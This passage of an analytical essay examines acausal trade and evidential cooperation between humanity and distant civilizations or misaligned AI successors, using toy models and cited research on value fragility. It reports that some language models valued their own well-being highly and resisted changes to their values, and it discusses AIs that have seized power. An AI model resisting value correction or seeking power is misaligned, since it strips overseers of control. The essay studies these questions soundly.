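Real partners are unlikely to have equal power. Tomasik thinks stronger parties will get more of what they want from any compromise, whether or not that seems fair. For rivals on Earth, he would base the terms on each side's chance of winning a fight. Distant civilizations can't fight, so the natural substitute is to base the terms on each side's resources.

A small group can still gain a lot from trade. In Treutlein's example, three quarters of civilizations have one set of values and a quarter have another. Without trade, the majority's values get 0.75 units and the minority's get 0.25. If the bargain weights each group in proportion to its size, they get about 0.92 and 0.39, increases of 23% and 56%.

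But when the AI has far more resources than humans, its default behavior matters more than trade. Suppose an AI has nine times the resources of the human civilization and no overlap with human values, and returns are the same as in the first model. Humans get 1 unit without trade and about 1.6 with it if the bargain is weighted by resources. An AI of the same size with an overlap of 0.07 would give humans the same extra 0.6 units without trade. If the two sides had equal resources, the overlap would have to be 0.41 to match what humans gain from trading with an AI that has no overlap. If misaligned successors are much more powerful than the average human-like civilization, a little overlap that they act on could be worth more than a good trading relationship.

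Partners with the same goals also count as allies in a bargain. In another of Treutlein's examples, two of three agents share a goal, the third has a different one, and they have 1 unit of surplus to divide between the two goals. The Nash solution gives two thirds of it to the shared goal. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which compares each agent's gain with the most it could have gained, divides the surplus evenly between the goals. Treutlein considers this a drawback because the second ally then adds nothing to the shared goal's portion. If distant agents use the Nash solution, a successor that shares human goals improves the terms humans get from all the other agents, a benefit that neither toy model includes.

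### How quickly returns diminish

The first model gives a large gain at zero overlap because it includes diminishing returns. Its results at zero overlap are the same as if value grew with the square root of the resources spent. A civilization that spends half its resources on each side's values produces √½, or about 0.71, units of value for each side. In Treutlein's version, which uses different units, each side's value rises from 0.50 to 0.71, the same 41% increase.

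If value grew in direct proportion to resources, half the resources would produce half the value and the gain from trade would disappear. If value grew with the logarithm of resources, returns would diminish faster, and the gain under Treutlein's formula would be about 70% when each side has 100 units of resources and 93% when each has a billion.

These figures assume that each side thinks the other's values are as common as its own. If each expects three quarters of civilizations to share its values, the increase falls from 41% to 5% with square-root returns, and from 93% to 30% with logarithmic returns and a billion units of resources. Each side then expects less help from the other and has less reason to offer any.

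Both partners can gain from trade even if only one of them has diminishing returns. In Treutlein's example, Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5. Alice's value grows in proportion to what anyone spends on her goal, as a paperclip maximizer's would, while Bob's returns diminish. If they act alone, she gets 10 units of value and he gets about 3.2. In the Nash solution, Alice spends 1.85 of her resources on Bob's goal, and Bob spends 3.15 of his on hers. She then gets 11.3 and he gets about 3.8. An AI with alien values can therefore be a useful trading partner even if its returns never diminish, as long as humans can do a lot with a small share of its resources.

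Increasing returns would have the opposite effect. Tomasik imagines an agent that values a happy brain in proportion to the square of its size. If two such agents wanted different kinds of brain, and each split its matter equally between the two kinds, each would get two half-sized brains of the kind it wanted. Together these would be worth half as much to it as the full-sized brain it could have built alone. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

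The gain from trade also depends on whether returns diminish within each region or across the whole universe. Bob gains because his first unit of resources in Alice's region is worth as much to him as his first unit at home. The same would be true of people who wanted a small utopia in every region of the universe, but not of people who would be satisfied with one utopia anywhere. Treutlein leaves this second kind of values out of most of his results. Oesterheld gives the example of someone who wants a particular theorem to be proved somewhere in the universe and sees no value in a second proof. In a universe large enough for acausal trade, somebody else has probably already proved it.

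## Whether our choices are evidence about agents with other values

Both toy models assumed that if humans chose the compromise, the distant AI would too. Real humans could count on this only if their choice were good evidence about the AI's choice, and the strength of that evidence may depend on how much humans and the AI share values.

### How overlap and influence combine

Finnveden's formula for the worth of helping a random civilization, f + (1 − f) × b/a, comes from comparing two options. Humans can benefit their own values by x units, where x is less than 1, or they can benefit the values of a randomly chosen civilization by 1 unit. There are N civilizations, and v(i) is the overlap between human values and those of civilization i. The average overlap is

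f = Σv(i) / N

Someone who ignores ECL cares about the random civilization only to the extent that its values overlap with human ones. The second option is then worth f, so it is better when x is below f.

ECL brings in what the other civilizations do. Let c(i) be the acausal influence humans have on civilization i. If humans benefit their own values, civilization i becomes more likely, by c(i), to benefit its own values by x units, which humans value at x × v(i). If humans help a random civilization, civilization i becomes more likely, by the same amount, to do likewise, which humans value at f. When N is large, the effect of the human choice at home is negligible, and the totals are

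benefiting one's own values: x × Σc(i)v(i)

helping a random civilization: f × Σc(i)

Helping is better when x is below f × Σc(i) / Σc(i)v(i). Since a is the average influence weighted by overlap, Σc(i)v(i) equals afN. Since b is the average weighted by lack of overlap, the rest of Σc(i) equals b(1 − f)N. The threshold for x is therefore

f × [afN + b(1 − f)N] / afN = f + (1 − f) × b/a

Suppose there are ten million civilizations, of which two million share all human values and eight million share none, so f is 0.2. A human choice raises the probability of a matching choice by 3 percentage points in the first group and 1 point in the second. If humans benefit their own values, they should expect 60,000 more like-minded civilizations to do the same, which is worth 60,000x. If humans help a random civilization, they should expect 140,000 more civilizations to do the same. Each one's help is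 worth 0.2 on average, for a total of 28,000. Helping is better when x is below about 0.47.

| Average overlap (f) | Worth of helping without ECL | With ECL, if b/a is 1/10 | With ECL, if b/a is 1/3 | With ECL, if b/a is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 1 |

With Finnveden's guesses of 18% for f and one third for b/a, ECL makes helping a random civilization about 2.5 times as valuable as it would otherwise be. If b/a stays at one third, the multiplier is 17 when f is 0.02 and 1.3 when f is 0.5. ECL makes the most difference for people who would otherwise care very little about other civilizations. Finnveden suspects that with more thought, his estimate of the multiplier would fall between 1.5 and 10.

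The same sums show how much each partner adds to the case for cooperating. When civilization i switches from its own values to helping at random, humans lose its default value, x × v(i), and gain f. Its contribution is therefore

c(i) × (f − x × v(i))

An alien optimizer shares no human values, so its contribution is c(i) × f. A civilization that shares every human value makes a negative contribution whenever x is greater than f, because humans would rather it kept pursuing their shared goals. Influence over like-minded agents is therefore a reason to cooperate less.

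All of this requires other civilizations to face a decision that resembles the human one. Finnveden's example is whether to put more effort into aligning AI with one's own values or into making AI cooperative toward distant civilizations. He also assumes that others face a similar x, and calls the whole assumption "a bit shaky". The ratio Σc(i) / Σc(i)v(i) excludes civilizations that face no such decision, because humans have no influence on them. It also excludes civilizations that care only about their own surroundings.

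### A million agents

Chi and Aldred describe a toy model with a million agents, of whom 10,000 share your values exactly and 990,000 want things you are indifferent to, such as paperclips. Each agent can either defect, which produces $1 worth of what it values, or cooperate, which produces $3 worth spread evenly over what all million agents value. Your choice raises the probability that another agent chooses the same way by 0.002 if it shares your values and by 0.001 if it doesn't.

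If you defect, you get $1 directly and an expected $20 from like-minded agents who also defect, or about $21. If you cooperate, 1% of each cooperator's $3, or 3 cents, goes to your values. You and the roughly 20 extra like-minded cooperators contribute about 63 cents. You can also expect 990 more cooperators among the agents with other values, and they contribute $29.70. Cooperating therefore yields about $30, nearly all of it from agents who don't share your values, compared with about $21 for defecting.

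This is Finnveden's condition with different numbers. Here f is 0.01 and b/a is one half, so a benefit to a random agent is worth about 0.5 times as much as a benefit to oneself. Cooperating turns $1 for oneself into $3 for others, so x is one third, which is well below 0.5.

Cooperation is worthwhile only if your influence on agents with other values is more than about 0.34 times your influence on like-minded ones, so Finnveden's guess of one third would leave you almost indifferent. If cooperating produced $10 instead of $3, the threshold for a large population would be only about 0.09. Chi and Aldred call the true ratio "highly contested" and take no joint position on it, though Chi thinks it is high enough for cooperation to be worthwhile.

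Another problem is that agents with very rare goals can lose by cooperating. Suppose only one of the million agents has a particular goal. If it cooperates, it can expect about a thousand others to do the same, but each spends only three ten-thousandths of a cent on its goal. It gets a third of a cent, compared with $1 for defecting. Chi and Aldred warn that agents in this position should defect, and that human cooperation is then no evidence that they will cooperate. With the influences in the example, a goal needs about a thousand supporters for cooperation to benefit them more than defection. An infinite universe would presumably contain enough supporters even for odd goals, but in a smaller one an AI with a widely shared goal would have more reason to join the pool than one with a unique goal.

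### Whether misaligned AIs are harder to influence

Finnveden's guesses leave out misaligned AIs because he assumes, for that calculation, that human choices have no bearing on theirs.

Finnveden has two main reasons for expecting our choices to be weaker evidence about what AIs choose than about what aliens choose. First, he notes in his overview of ECL's implications that an AI's mind probably differs more from a human mind than an evolved alien's does. Second, his model requires both sides to face comparable decisions. An alien species that has not yet built powerful AI must decide how much effort to spend on alignment and how much on making AI cooperative, much as humans do. An AI that already controls its galaxy does not face that decision. For now Finnveden leans toward cooperating with evolved civilizations, though he says that on reflection he might find cooperation with misaligned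 AIs just as reasonable.

Neither ground has much to do with goals. An AI that inherited its creators' love of pleasure would still have an AI's mind and be in an AI's situation, so humans might have no more influence on it than on a paperclip maximizer. The link between values and influence could therefore be fairly strong among evolved species but nearly absent among their AI successors.

Knowledge can weaken the link too. Finnveden notes that people who follow evidential decision theory can influence only what they haven't yet learned about. A superintelligence that had already worked out how civilizations like ours behave would gain nothing by treating its own choice as evidence about them. Chi and Aldred note that trade needs both sides to expect a benefit. It could therefore fail even if humans regarded their own choice as excellent evidence about the AI.

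Adding misaligned AIs to the model has a limited effect, assuming they are as numerous as evolved civilizations and share no human values. If humans have no influence on them, ECL still makes helping a random civilization 2.5 times as valuable. If humans influence them as much as they influence aliens with unfamiliar values, it becomes about 4.4 times as valuable. Finnveden similarly judges that including AIs would at most double the effect, because he doesn't expect them to greatly outnumber evolved civilizations. With or without this influence, the average overlap across the enlarged pool falls to 9%, so helping a random member is worth about 0.39 or 0.23 of an equal benefit to human values, respectively.

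### The case that influence follows values

DiGiovanni thinks ECL may give no practical guidance to humans and early AIs, and probably gives none to advanced superintelligences either. He finds it plausible that agents' choices correlate much more with the choices of agents who share their values than with those of other agents. If so, human cooperation would mostly be evidence about agents who were already pursuing human goals, and humans would prefer those agents to keep doing that. He wrote in a later note that the argument "basically holds up", though he considers other topics more important.

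Jim's 2023 essay *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, about whether ECL should change which problems people work on, gives a fuller account of why influence might be so narrow. He no longer stands by all of it and thinks DiGiovanni makes the same case better. He imagines Alice, who wants to reduce suffering and has just learned about ECL. He argues that for her decision to be evidence about another agent's, the two must share a decision theory, process information similarly enough to reach the same beliefs about whether their decisions are linked, and have seen compatible evidence.

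This condition is hard for humans to satisfy because Alice might respond to the same argument differently depending on her mood or on who explained it to her. Jim doubts that her decision is linked even to the one she would have made on another day. He compares similar minds to similar animals. Two animals that look and behave alike usually have a common ancestor, and convergent evolution produces close matches much less often. An agent whose decisions were linked to Alice's would therefore probably have a similar history, and so roughly the same values.

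Some linked agents might still have different values from Alice. But they would have reached her way of deciding by a narrow and unusual path, and Jim sees no reason to think their values would be typical of cooperative agents. Alice therefore couldn't infer their values from what most civilizations want, and simulating them accurately would use resources she could have spent on her own goal. If she guesses, Jim thinks she is more likely to give something up for nothing than to gain from trade.

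Part of this argument is weaker than it seems. If a bad mood can break the link between Alice and her near-copies, it lowers a as well as b, and the decision depends on their ratio. Jim treats decisions as either linked or not, which makes this hard to see. His comparison with evolution does bear on the ratio, because it gives a reason why links with like-minded agents should survive more often than links with others.

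His worry about guessing wrong also applies less to some kinds of help. Chi and Aldred expect nearly any agent interested in ECL to welcome more opportunities to trade, so making future AIs more cooperative would serve such agents whatever their goals. We would still not know which specific goals to help with, such as building monuments or paperclips.

### The case that the reasoning is the same whatever the goal

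The opposing argument starts from the fact that the reasoning behind ECL doesn't refer to any particular goal. Finnveden considers two groups of people who want to improve the long-term future, one whose values favor working mainly on creating good things and one whose values favor working mainly on preventing bad things such as suffering. The argument for helping the other group is almost word for word the same for both. If members of either group accept it because of its logic, their decision should be equally good evidence about people in both. Finnveden adds that people from both groups have thought about ECL in similar ways. Oesterheld discusses the underlying idea that an agent's rationality is independent of its values.

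Finnveden also replies to this argument. People learn how persuasive ECL is largely by watching what others decide. Once they have taken that into account, their own decision may be new evidence only about agents very like themselves in very similar situations, and being very like them may include having the same values. Finnveden is quite uncertain, but he guesses that his decisions are at least 10% as much evidence about people with different values as about people who share his. This figure averages over his uncertainty, so it doesn't require a uniformly weak link. Someone would also arrive at 10% if they thought there was a 10% chance that values make no difference and a 90% chance that their decisions are no evidence at all about people with different values. Because the guess is about other humans, it gives little support to any particular figure for aliens or AIs.

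Chi and Aldred extend the argument beyond humans. If there is one correct way to reason, intelligent agents should tend to find it. If there isn't, the agents that survive and succeed should still tend to reason in similarly effective ways. Some of them would cooperate with their copies, think about the implications, and discover something like ECL. This is a reason to think other agents will have the idea, but it doesn't establish that a human decision to act on it is further evidence about their decisions. An AI that had long cooperated with distant agents for good reasons would continue whether or not humans joined in.

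Supporters of ECL try to close this gap by making the decision more abstract. Humans and AIs have very different options today, but both can decide whether to commit to benefiting everyone who takes part in ECL. If this commitment is a natural idea for many kinds of agent, they all face the same choice when they consider it, and one agent's commitment is evidence about the others'.

A skeptic answers that intending to help is different from making one's future self help. Suppose a person commits today to help, and tomorrow faces an option that is bad for her own values but good for many other values. Her choice tomorrow is evidence about agents in that specific situation, but much less clearly evidence about whether agents elsewhere made the general commitment, because by then she already knows what she intended. She could instead try to change her motives, perhaps by joining a community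 with different values. But that might be hard to undo if she later rejected the argument, and such a specific step has fewer counterparts elsewhere.

Another defense is that far more depends on each decision if our choices are linked to many kinds of agent than if they are linked only to exact copies, because more agents are affected. We might therefore act as though the link were broad even if we doubted it. A commenter on Finnveden's post objected that this is a wager on being linked to agents who aren't exact copies, and such agents could still share our values. If they do, the wager is a reason to pursue those values, which we would have done anyway.

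### When a partly similar partner is worth more

If influence rises with shared values, the best partner must differ from humans enough to offer a gain but resemble them enough to be influenced. The expression for each partner's contribution, c(i) × (f − x × v(i)), gives a rough estimate of the best balance. In this example, f is 0.18 and x is one quarter, so humans can do four times as much for others as for themselves. Influence is 1 for an agent with all human values and falls linearly as overlap falls.

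| Influence on an agent with no human values | Contribution of an alien optimizer | Contribution of a successor with 0.3 overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.180 | 0.105 |
| 1/3 | 0.060 | 0.056 |
| 1/10 | 0.018 | 0.039 |

An alien optimizer and a partial-value successor are about equally good trading partners when influence on the alien is 0.3 times influence on a like-minded agent. The alien is the better partner only if the ratio is higher. Finnveden's guess for aliens is close to 0.3, while his lower bound for humans with other values is well below it. The table leaves out the value humans would get from the successor even without trade.

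The ranking depends heavily on the straight line. If the difference between human and artificial minds limits our influence on all misaligned AIs to the same level, the alien optimizer contributes more whatever that level is, by the same proportion as in the first row. DiGiovanni's view leads to the opposite ranking only if values themselves, rather than something that tends to accompany them, link one agent's choices to another's.

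### How quickly weak influence reduces the gain

Treutlein works out when a compromise benefits both sides if agents are unsure who else exists. He gives each agent a type, which covers its values and its situation. He assumes that an agent's total utility is the sum of what happens in each region, and that it doesn't matter which region is which. With a very large number of agents, what an agent does for itself at home is a negligible part of its total. For two types, a compromise benefits an agent when

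p × G > (1 − p) × L

Here p is the probability an agent gives to a random other agent being of the other type, G is what it gains when an agent of the other type compromises, and L is what it loses when an agent of its own type does. If G is three times L, p has to be above one quarter for trade to be worthwhile. An agent certain that everyone else was of its own type would have no reason to trade. Treutlein argues that p can also include doubts about whether others reason similarly, so an agent whose decisions don't correlate with humans' decisions counts much like one that doesn't exist.

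If two sets of values are equally common, but each side has only a third as much influence on the other as on agents who share its values, the effect is the same as if each side believed that three quarters of all agents shared its values. The calculations about diminishing returns can therefore also be applied to weak influence. The figures below come from Treutlein's formulas for this kind of trade and, in the logarithmic case, assume that each side has a billion units of resources.

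| Influence on the other side, relative to one's own | Share spent on the other side (square-root returns) | Gain from trade (square-root returns) | Share spent on the other side (logarithmic returns) | Gain from trade (logarithmic returns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 41% | 50% | 93% |
| 1/3 | 10% | 5% | 25% | 30% |
| 1/10 | 1% | 0.5% | 9% | 8% |

With square-root returns, the gain falls roughly with the square of relative influence, which Treutlein calls a "double decrease". Each side spends less on the other because it expects less in return, and it also gives less weight to what the other side spends. People with resource-satiable values are closer to the logarithmic case, so they could still gain something worthwhile from partners they barely influence, but people whose returns diminish slowly would gain almost nothing.

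Treutlein's equilibrium results don't determine the size of the influence. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing its own action while the others keep theirs fixed. Distant civilizations in such an equilibrium each pursue their own values and ignore everyone else. He therefore uses dependency equilibria, a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, in which each agent's action is the best one given what it would expect others to do if it took that action. Mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma can be such an equilibrium. Treutlein proves that any outcome everyone prefers to a Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium for some set of beliefs about how the agents' actions are correlated. Cooperation with an alien optimizer is therefore consistent with rational choice, but so are many other outcomes, and the proof doesn't show that the beliefs required for cooperation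 are justified.

Members of a subgroup can also sometimes do better by leaving the Nash bargaining solution and cooperating only with one another, as Treutlein shows. A compromise is stable if no subgroup would gain by leaving it, and whether one exists depends on how the outsiders respond. If utilities add up across regions, a stable compromise always exists when those who leave expect the outsiders to choose whichever efficient policy is worst for the subgroup. If the outsiders instead go back to pursuing their own values, there may be no stable compromise.

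Humans and partial-value successors would be a natural subgroup of this kind, since they would value some of the same goods and perhaps have stronger influence on one another. But if they excluded alien optimizers, other groups could likewise exclude them. Chi and Aldred similarly argue that agents who cooperate only with those who know how to help them should expect others to do the same. A human civilization that helped only agents with human-like goals would have evidence that distant civilizations help only agents like themselves, and most of those civilizations might not consider humans similar enough to help.

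### How language models reason about such choices

No one can observe a distant superintelligence, but researchers can ask present-day AI systems how they would choose. The standard test is Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a second box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the player to take both. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because doing so is evidence that it is full. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the choice can't change what is already in the closed box.

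Oesterheld and several coauthors asked language models questions of this kind in *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (2024). Some questions had uncontroversially correct answers and tested whether a model understood the problem, while others, on which decision theorists disagree, tested which theory it favored. The models differed considerably in which theory they favored, but each was fairly consistent across types of question. Models that understood the problems better also tended to favor evidential decision theory more.

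That last result modestly supports the idea that capable reasoners converge on a theory that permits acausal trade. The support is only modest because all the models learned from human writing, including human arguments about Newcomb's problem. Jim thinks this kind of common origin explains most similarity between minds, and AIs built by other species would not have the same origin. Models have also become far more capable since 2024, and a model's stated preference for a theory may not match what it does when something is at stake.

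The study also measured attitudes to decision theory, but not whether those attitudes depend on a model's goals, which is where DiGiovanni and his opponents disagree. Researchers could test this more directly by training otherwise identical models to pursue different goals, then checking how well each model's choice to cooperate predicted the others'. If their choices stayed closely linked, DiGiovanni's view would look less likely for AIs of similar design. However, a paperclip maximizer built by another species would differ from humans in much more than its goal.

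## How much value survives a small difference in goals

An AI's goals most directly affect its default value. In the toy models, an AI with a value overlap of 0.5 did half as much good with its galaxies as humans would have. But we can't work out the overlap by counting shared values. A successor with nine of ten human values might do 90% as much good as an aligned AI, or almost none. In the second case, its default value is barely higher than a paperclip maximizer's, which removes the simplest reason to prefer it.

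### Why one missing value might ruin the rest

Yudkowsky believes that human value is fragile. In an essay on how far people can trust agents with other values, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes him as arguing that losing any one of several dimensions of value would leave the future worthless. These include boredom, contact with reality (without which people might spend their lives in machines that feed them false experiences), and consciousness (without which a civilization could spread across the stars and nobody in it would feel anything). Yudkowsky thinks small errors matter too. If an exact description of worthwhile happiness took 1,000 bytes, he would expect the value of the resulting universe to fall rapidly as the description changed.

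Carlsmith thinks the closest thing to a formal argument that a small difference in goals leaves almost no value is "extremal Goodhart". Two goals may agree well over the outcomes people normally consider. But a very powerful AI searches a far larger range and picks the outcome its own goal ranks highest, and the two goals may no longer agree about outcomes that extreme. If they don't, humans should expect the result to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter, which is worth almost nothing to them.

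Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, give the example of an AI that controls two railway switches. Humans score the four possible settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one makes two trains crash. The AI agrees about the first three settings but gives the crash a score of 1, so it always chooses the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that if humans consider no outcome perfect, disagreement about a single outcome can be enough for such a disaster. When outcomes vary continuously, an AI can be disastrous however closely its scores are required to match human scores.

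Agents that are possible may still be unlikely, though. In the continuous case, the proof constructs an agent whose preferences match humans' almost everywhere but spike sharply at the outcome humans like least. Cross and colleagues call this agent unnatural and expect most agents that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Measuring the risk would require knowing how often training produces each set of values, which nobody knows. Carlsmith similarly notes that the Goodhart argument is incomplete until someone explains when and why the agreement breaks down. He also cites Katja Grace's point that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific kinds of small difference, and many people would not call one of them, the loss of consciousness, small.

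### When values multiply

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, a 2025 essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill, the case for collapse rests on how good things combine. The value of a future might be a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, so that a very low score on one drags down the whole. Suppose there are five factors, and each independently takes a random value between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average product is

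2⁻⁵ ≈ 0.03

A future better than three quarters of the others is worth only 0.034, while the best 0.1% are worth about 0.48 or more. Only about 1.5% of futures are worth at least half that much.

The same arithmetic applies to AI successors. In the table, a score of 1 means the AI does as well on that factor as humans could want.

| The successor's scores on five factors | Value if factors average | Value if factors multiply |
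|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on all five | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| 1 on four, 0.5 on the fifth | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 1 on four, 0.1 on the fifth | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| 1 on four, 0 on the fifth | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.5 on all five | 0.50 | 0.03 |

If the total value of an outcome is the product of how well it satisfies each human value, leaving one value out does much more damage than giving it too little weight. A successor that cared too little about freedom might still be worth half as much as an aligned AI, but one that left no freedom at all would be worth nothing.

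Multiplying the factors also makes some successors much better trading partners. Suppose a successor scores 1 on four factors and 0 on the fifth, and supplying the fifth would take 5% of its resources. A deal could raise the value of its galaxies from 0 to 0.95. An alien optimizer that gave humans 5% of its galaxies would provide only 0.05. Without a deal, the successor provides no more value than the alien, but the same sacrifice from it does nineteen times as much good. This works only if the missing factor is compatible with what the successor wants. It would not work with a successor that lacks boredom, because any variety would displace what that successor values most.

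Forethought calls a future "mostly great" if it is at least half as valuable as the best one humanity could realistically achieve. If every galaxy counts equally, a mostly great future must use a large share of the 20 billion galaxies within reach in nearly the best way. Forethought expects the best uses of matter to be far better than almost all others. A successor with a slightly different idea of happiness could easily miss them.

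Believing that value has an upper limit may not make small differences in goals matter less. If the limit applies to the whole universe, one civilization changes the total so little that the value it adds is still almost proportional to its resources. If the limit applies only to what humanity achieves, small differences matter less, but people who hold this view have little reason to care about distant galaxies or to trade with whoever controls them. Even then, Forethought calculates that if bad things count separately from good ones, misusing one star in 10²² could keep a future from being mostly great.

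Most of this is about whether a future achieves more than half of the possible value. A successor that achieved 30% would fail Forethought's test, yet its galaxies would be worth far more to humans than galaxies of paperclips. Showing that excellent futures are rare is easier than showing that all the others are nearly worthless.

### What happens to values an AI leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that under scarcity, a strong optimizer eventually won't produce a good it doesn't care about, even by accident. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. An AI pursues a goal that includes only some of these attributes. If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up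 at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the AI could reduce it further and use the freed resources for something it wanted.

How much the person loses depends on how low the attributes left out of the system's goal can fall. One example is a system that recommends online content, where the person values four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best outcome has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Suppose the system maximizes only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero. It ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two. The total is then 14.1, which is 71% of the best possible value even though the system ignores half of the attributes the person values.

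This is equivalent to the earlier model of values as directions. If total value is the sum of four equally important values, each with these diminishing returns, a successor with three of them has an overlap of 0.87, and a successor with only one still has an overlap of 0.5. If total value were their product instead, the overlap would be zero in both cases.

The loss can grow without limit only if at least one omitted attribute can fall very far and changing the world enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. One way to meet the second condition is for each attribute to bring less and less benefit, relative to the resources it uses, as it increases. In a distant galaxy, many omitted goods can't fall far. For example, the galaxy has no friendship before an AI arrives, so an AI that ignores friendship can't reduce it. Freedom from suffering can fall much further because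 there is almost no limit to how much suffering an AI could create, which is why Tomasik worries more about some near misses than about paperclips.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the person gains if the robot has to leave the omitted attributes at their original level, or if the person can keep correcting the robot's goal. Humans can't correct a distant AI, but a trade could have a similar effect to the first remedy if the AI agreed not to let something humans value fall to its minimum.

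An AI can also have all the right values in the wrong proportions. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, which discusses when maximizing a substitute for one's real goal does harm, Neth (2026) objects that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell looked only at goals with attributes missing. In response, Cross and colleagues study agents that value every attribute humans do but weigh them differently. Such an agent always increases one attribute when it can do so without reducing another. But among the outcomes where no such improvement is possible, it may choose the one humans like least. A restaurant AI that valued both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction might serve as many meals as possible and let satisfaction fall to nothing.

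In another of their examples, humans value attribute a twice as much as attribute b, and the AI does the reverse. If the two attributes can add up to at most 1, the AI produces only b, and humans get half the value they could have had. If instead the squares of the attributes can add up to at most 1, returns diminish, so the AI produces some of each and humans get 80% of the value they could have had. Diminishing returns, which also made trade easier, therefore reduce what humans lose to an AI with skewed priorities.

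### Estimates of a gradual loss

The person who guessed that half the value of a misaligned future comes from acausal trade thinks small differences in values do fairly little damage. In 2024, they estimated that, compared with a future under their own control, a future under other humans' control would have about two-thirds of the value and a future under a misaligned AI about a ninth, before counting trade. If trade accounts for half of the misaligned future's value, it adds another ninth, bringing the total to about 22%.

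They had very little confidence in these numbers but gave some reasons for them. They expected people who care about using vast amounts of computing power to reach similar views after careful thought, and to direct more than half of the distant resources under human control. They were more pessimistic about AIs, partly because an AI that has seized power is atypical. Its developers presumably tried and failed to stop it from wanting power, which suggests that they also failed to give it the other values they intended.

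An average of one ninth could mean that every misaligned AI achieves about 11% of the possible value, or that one in nine achieves nearly all of it and the rest achieve nothing. Partial overlap would be common in the first case but almost nonexistent in the second, so the estimate doesn't rule out that value is fragile.

### The same argument applied to people

Carlsmith points out that the Goodhart argument, as usually stated, doesn't require two agents' values to differ by any minimum amount, so it should also apply between humans. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with life in an experience machine. By Yudkowsky's account, those friends would destroy nearly all value if they controlled the future. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, often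 think alike and belong to the same communities. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city and then separate. The theories agree about stealing from the poor, but they diverge completely when followed to extremes. Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of pleasure could diverge in the same way, and so could one person's values before and after reading a book that changed them a little.

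Carlsmith thinks a great many people would do much better than a paperclip maximizer, but he argues that anyone who believes in fragility has to explain why it wouldn't apply to humans. One possible explanation is that people would agree after enough reflection, but he considers this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has properly defended. Another is that many human wants may be satisfied before they come into conflict, but then developers might be able to give AIs wants of that kind too.

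If value is as fragile as Yudkowsky believes, AI successors that share only some human values would produce almost nothing of value to humans by default. The same would be true of aligned AIs built by other species, since their creators' values differ from human ones in many ways, and it might be true of human civilizations in other branches of history. Nearly every potential partner would then matter only for what it offered in trade. But if humans can count on other humans to produce something fairly good, values can differ somewhat without ruining everything, and some misaligned AIs may have values close enough to human ones. Humans share bodies and genes that AIs lack, however, so the acceptable range might include people but few or no AIs.

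### Whether an alien optimizer's future could be good anyway

A different challenge to the idea that value collapses is that a future may be valuable even if the AI in charge has no human goals. Total utilitarians want to maximize well-being or the satisfaction of preferences, and in principle it doesn't matter to them whose. An AI could enjoy making paperclips as a person enjoys owning a luxury watch, and that enjoyment might matter even though neither object matters much in itself.

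This argument depends on unaligned AIs being conscious, at least for utilitarians who care only about experience. Its supporters note that humans and octopuses are probably both conscious, although their last common ancestor was a very simple animal that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved twice in such different nervous systems, it may not be rare among complex minds. Supporters also doubt that aligned AIs would serve utilitarian aims especially well, because few humans want to create as many happy minds as possible, and many would rather preserve wild habitats than use the land for that purpose. On this view, it is unclear whether aligning AI makes the future better or worse by utilitarian standards. Aligning AI is still clearly valuable to people who care about the survival of those alive today.

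The main weakness is that a paperclip maximizer has no reason to create more minds than it needs for its work. The person who proposed the one-ninth estimate expects the well-being of minds used for labor to be a tiny part of the good or bad in the future. Forethought's view that the best uses of matter are far better than ordinary ones supports this. So an alien optimizer may create positive value by default, but probably much less than a successor that wanted happy minds for their own sake.

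### What current language models prefer

Researchers can at least measure the preferences of current AI systems. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models repeated choices between pairs from a set of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then assigned each outcome a utility and checked how well these utilities predicted each model's other choices. The predictions were better for larger models, and the largest ones had circular preferences less than 1% of the time.

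More capable models also had more similar preferences. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because developers train them on much the same data. If training data shapes values this strongly, misaligned successors that share none of their creators' values might be rare.

The preferences were oddly weighted, though. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, valued one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American lives, and valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. It resembled the agents Cross and colleagues describe, which care about the right things but weigh them differently from humans. Larger models were also less willing to have their values changed.

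Several studies from 2026 cast doubt on how much these choices reveal. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices that five models made as part of different tasks, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The broad ranking of kinds of outcome stayed much the same across tasks, but the rates at which models traded one outcome for another, such as lives in different regions, changed by a median factor of 2.47. This makes it hard to treat a ratio of ten to one as a fixed fact about a model.

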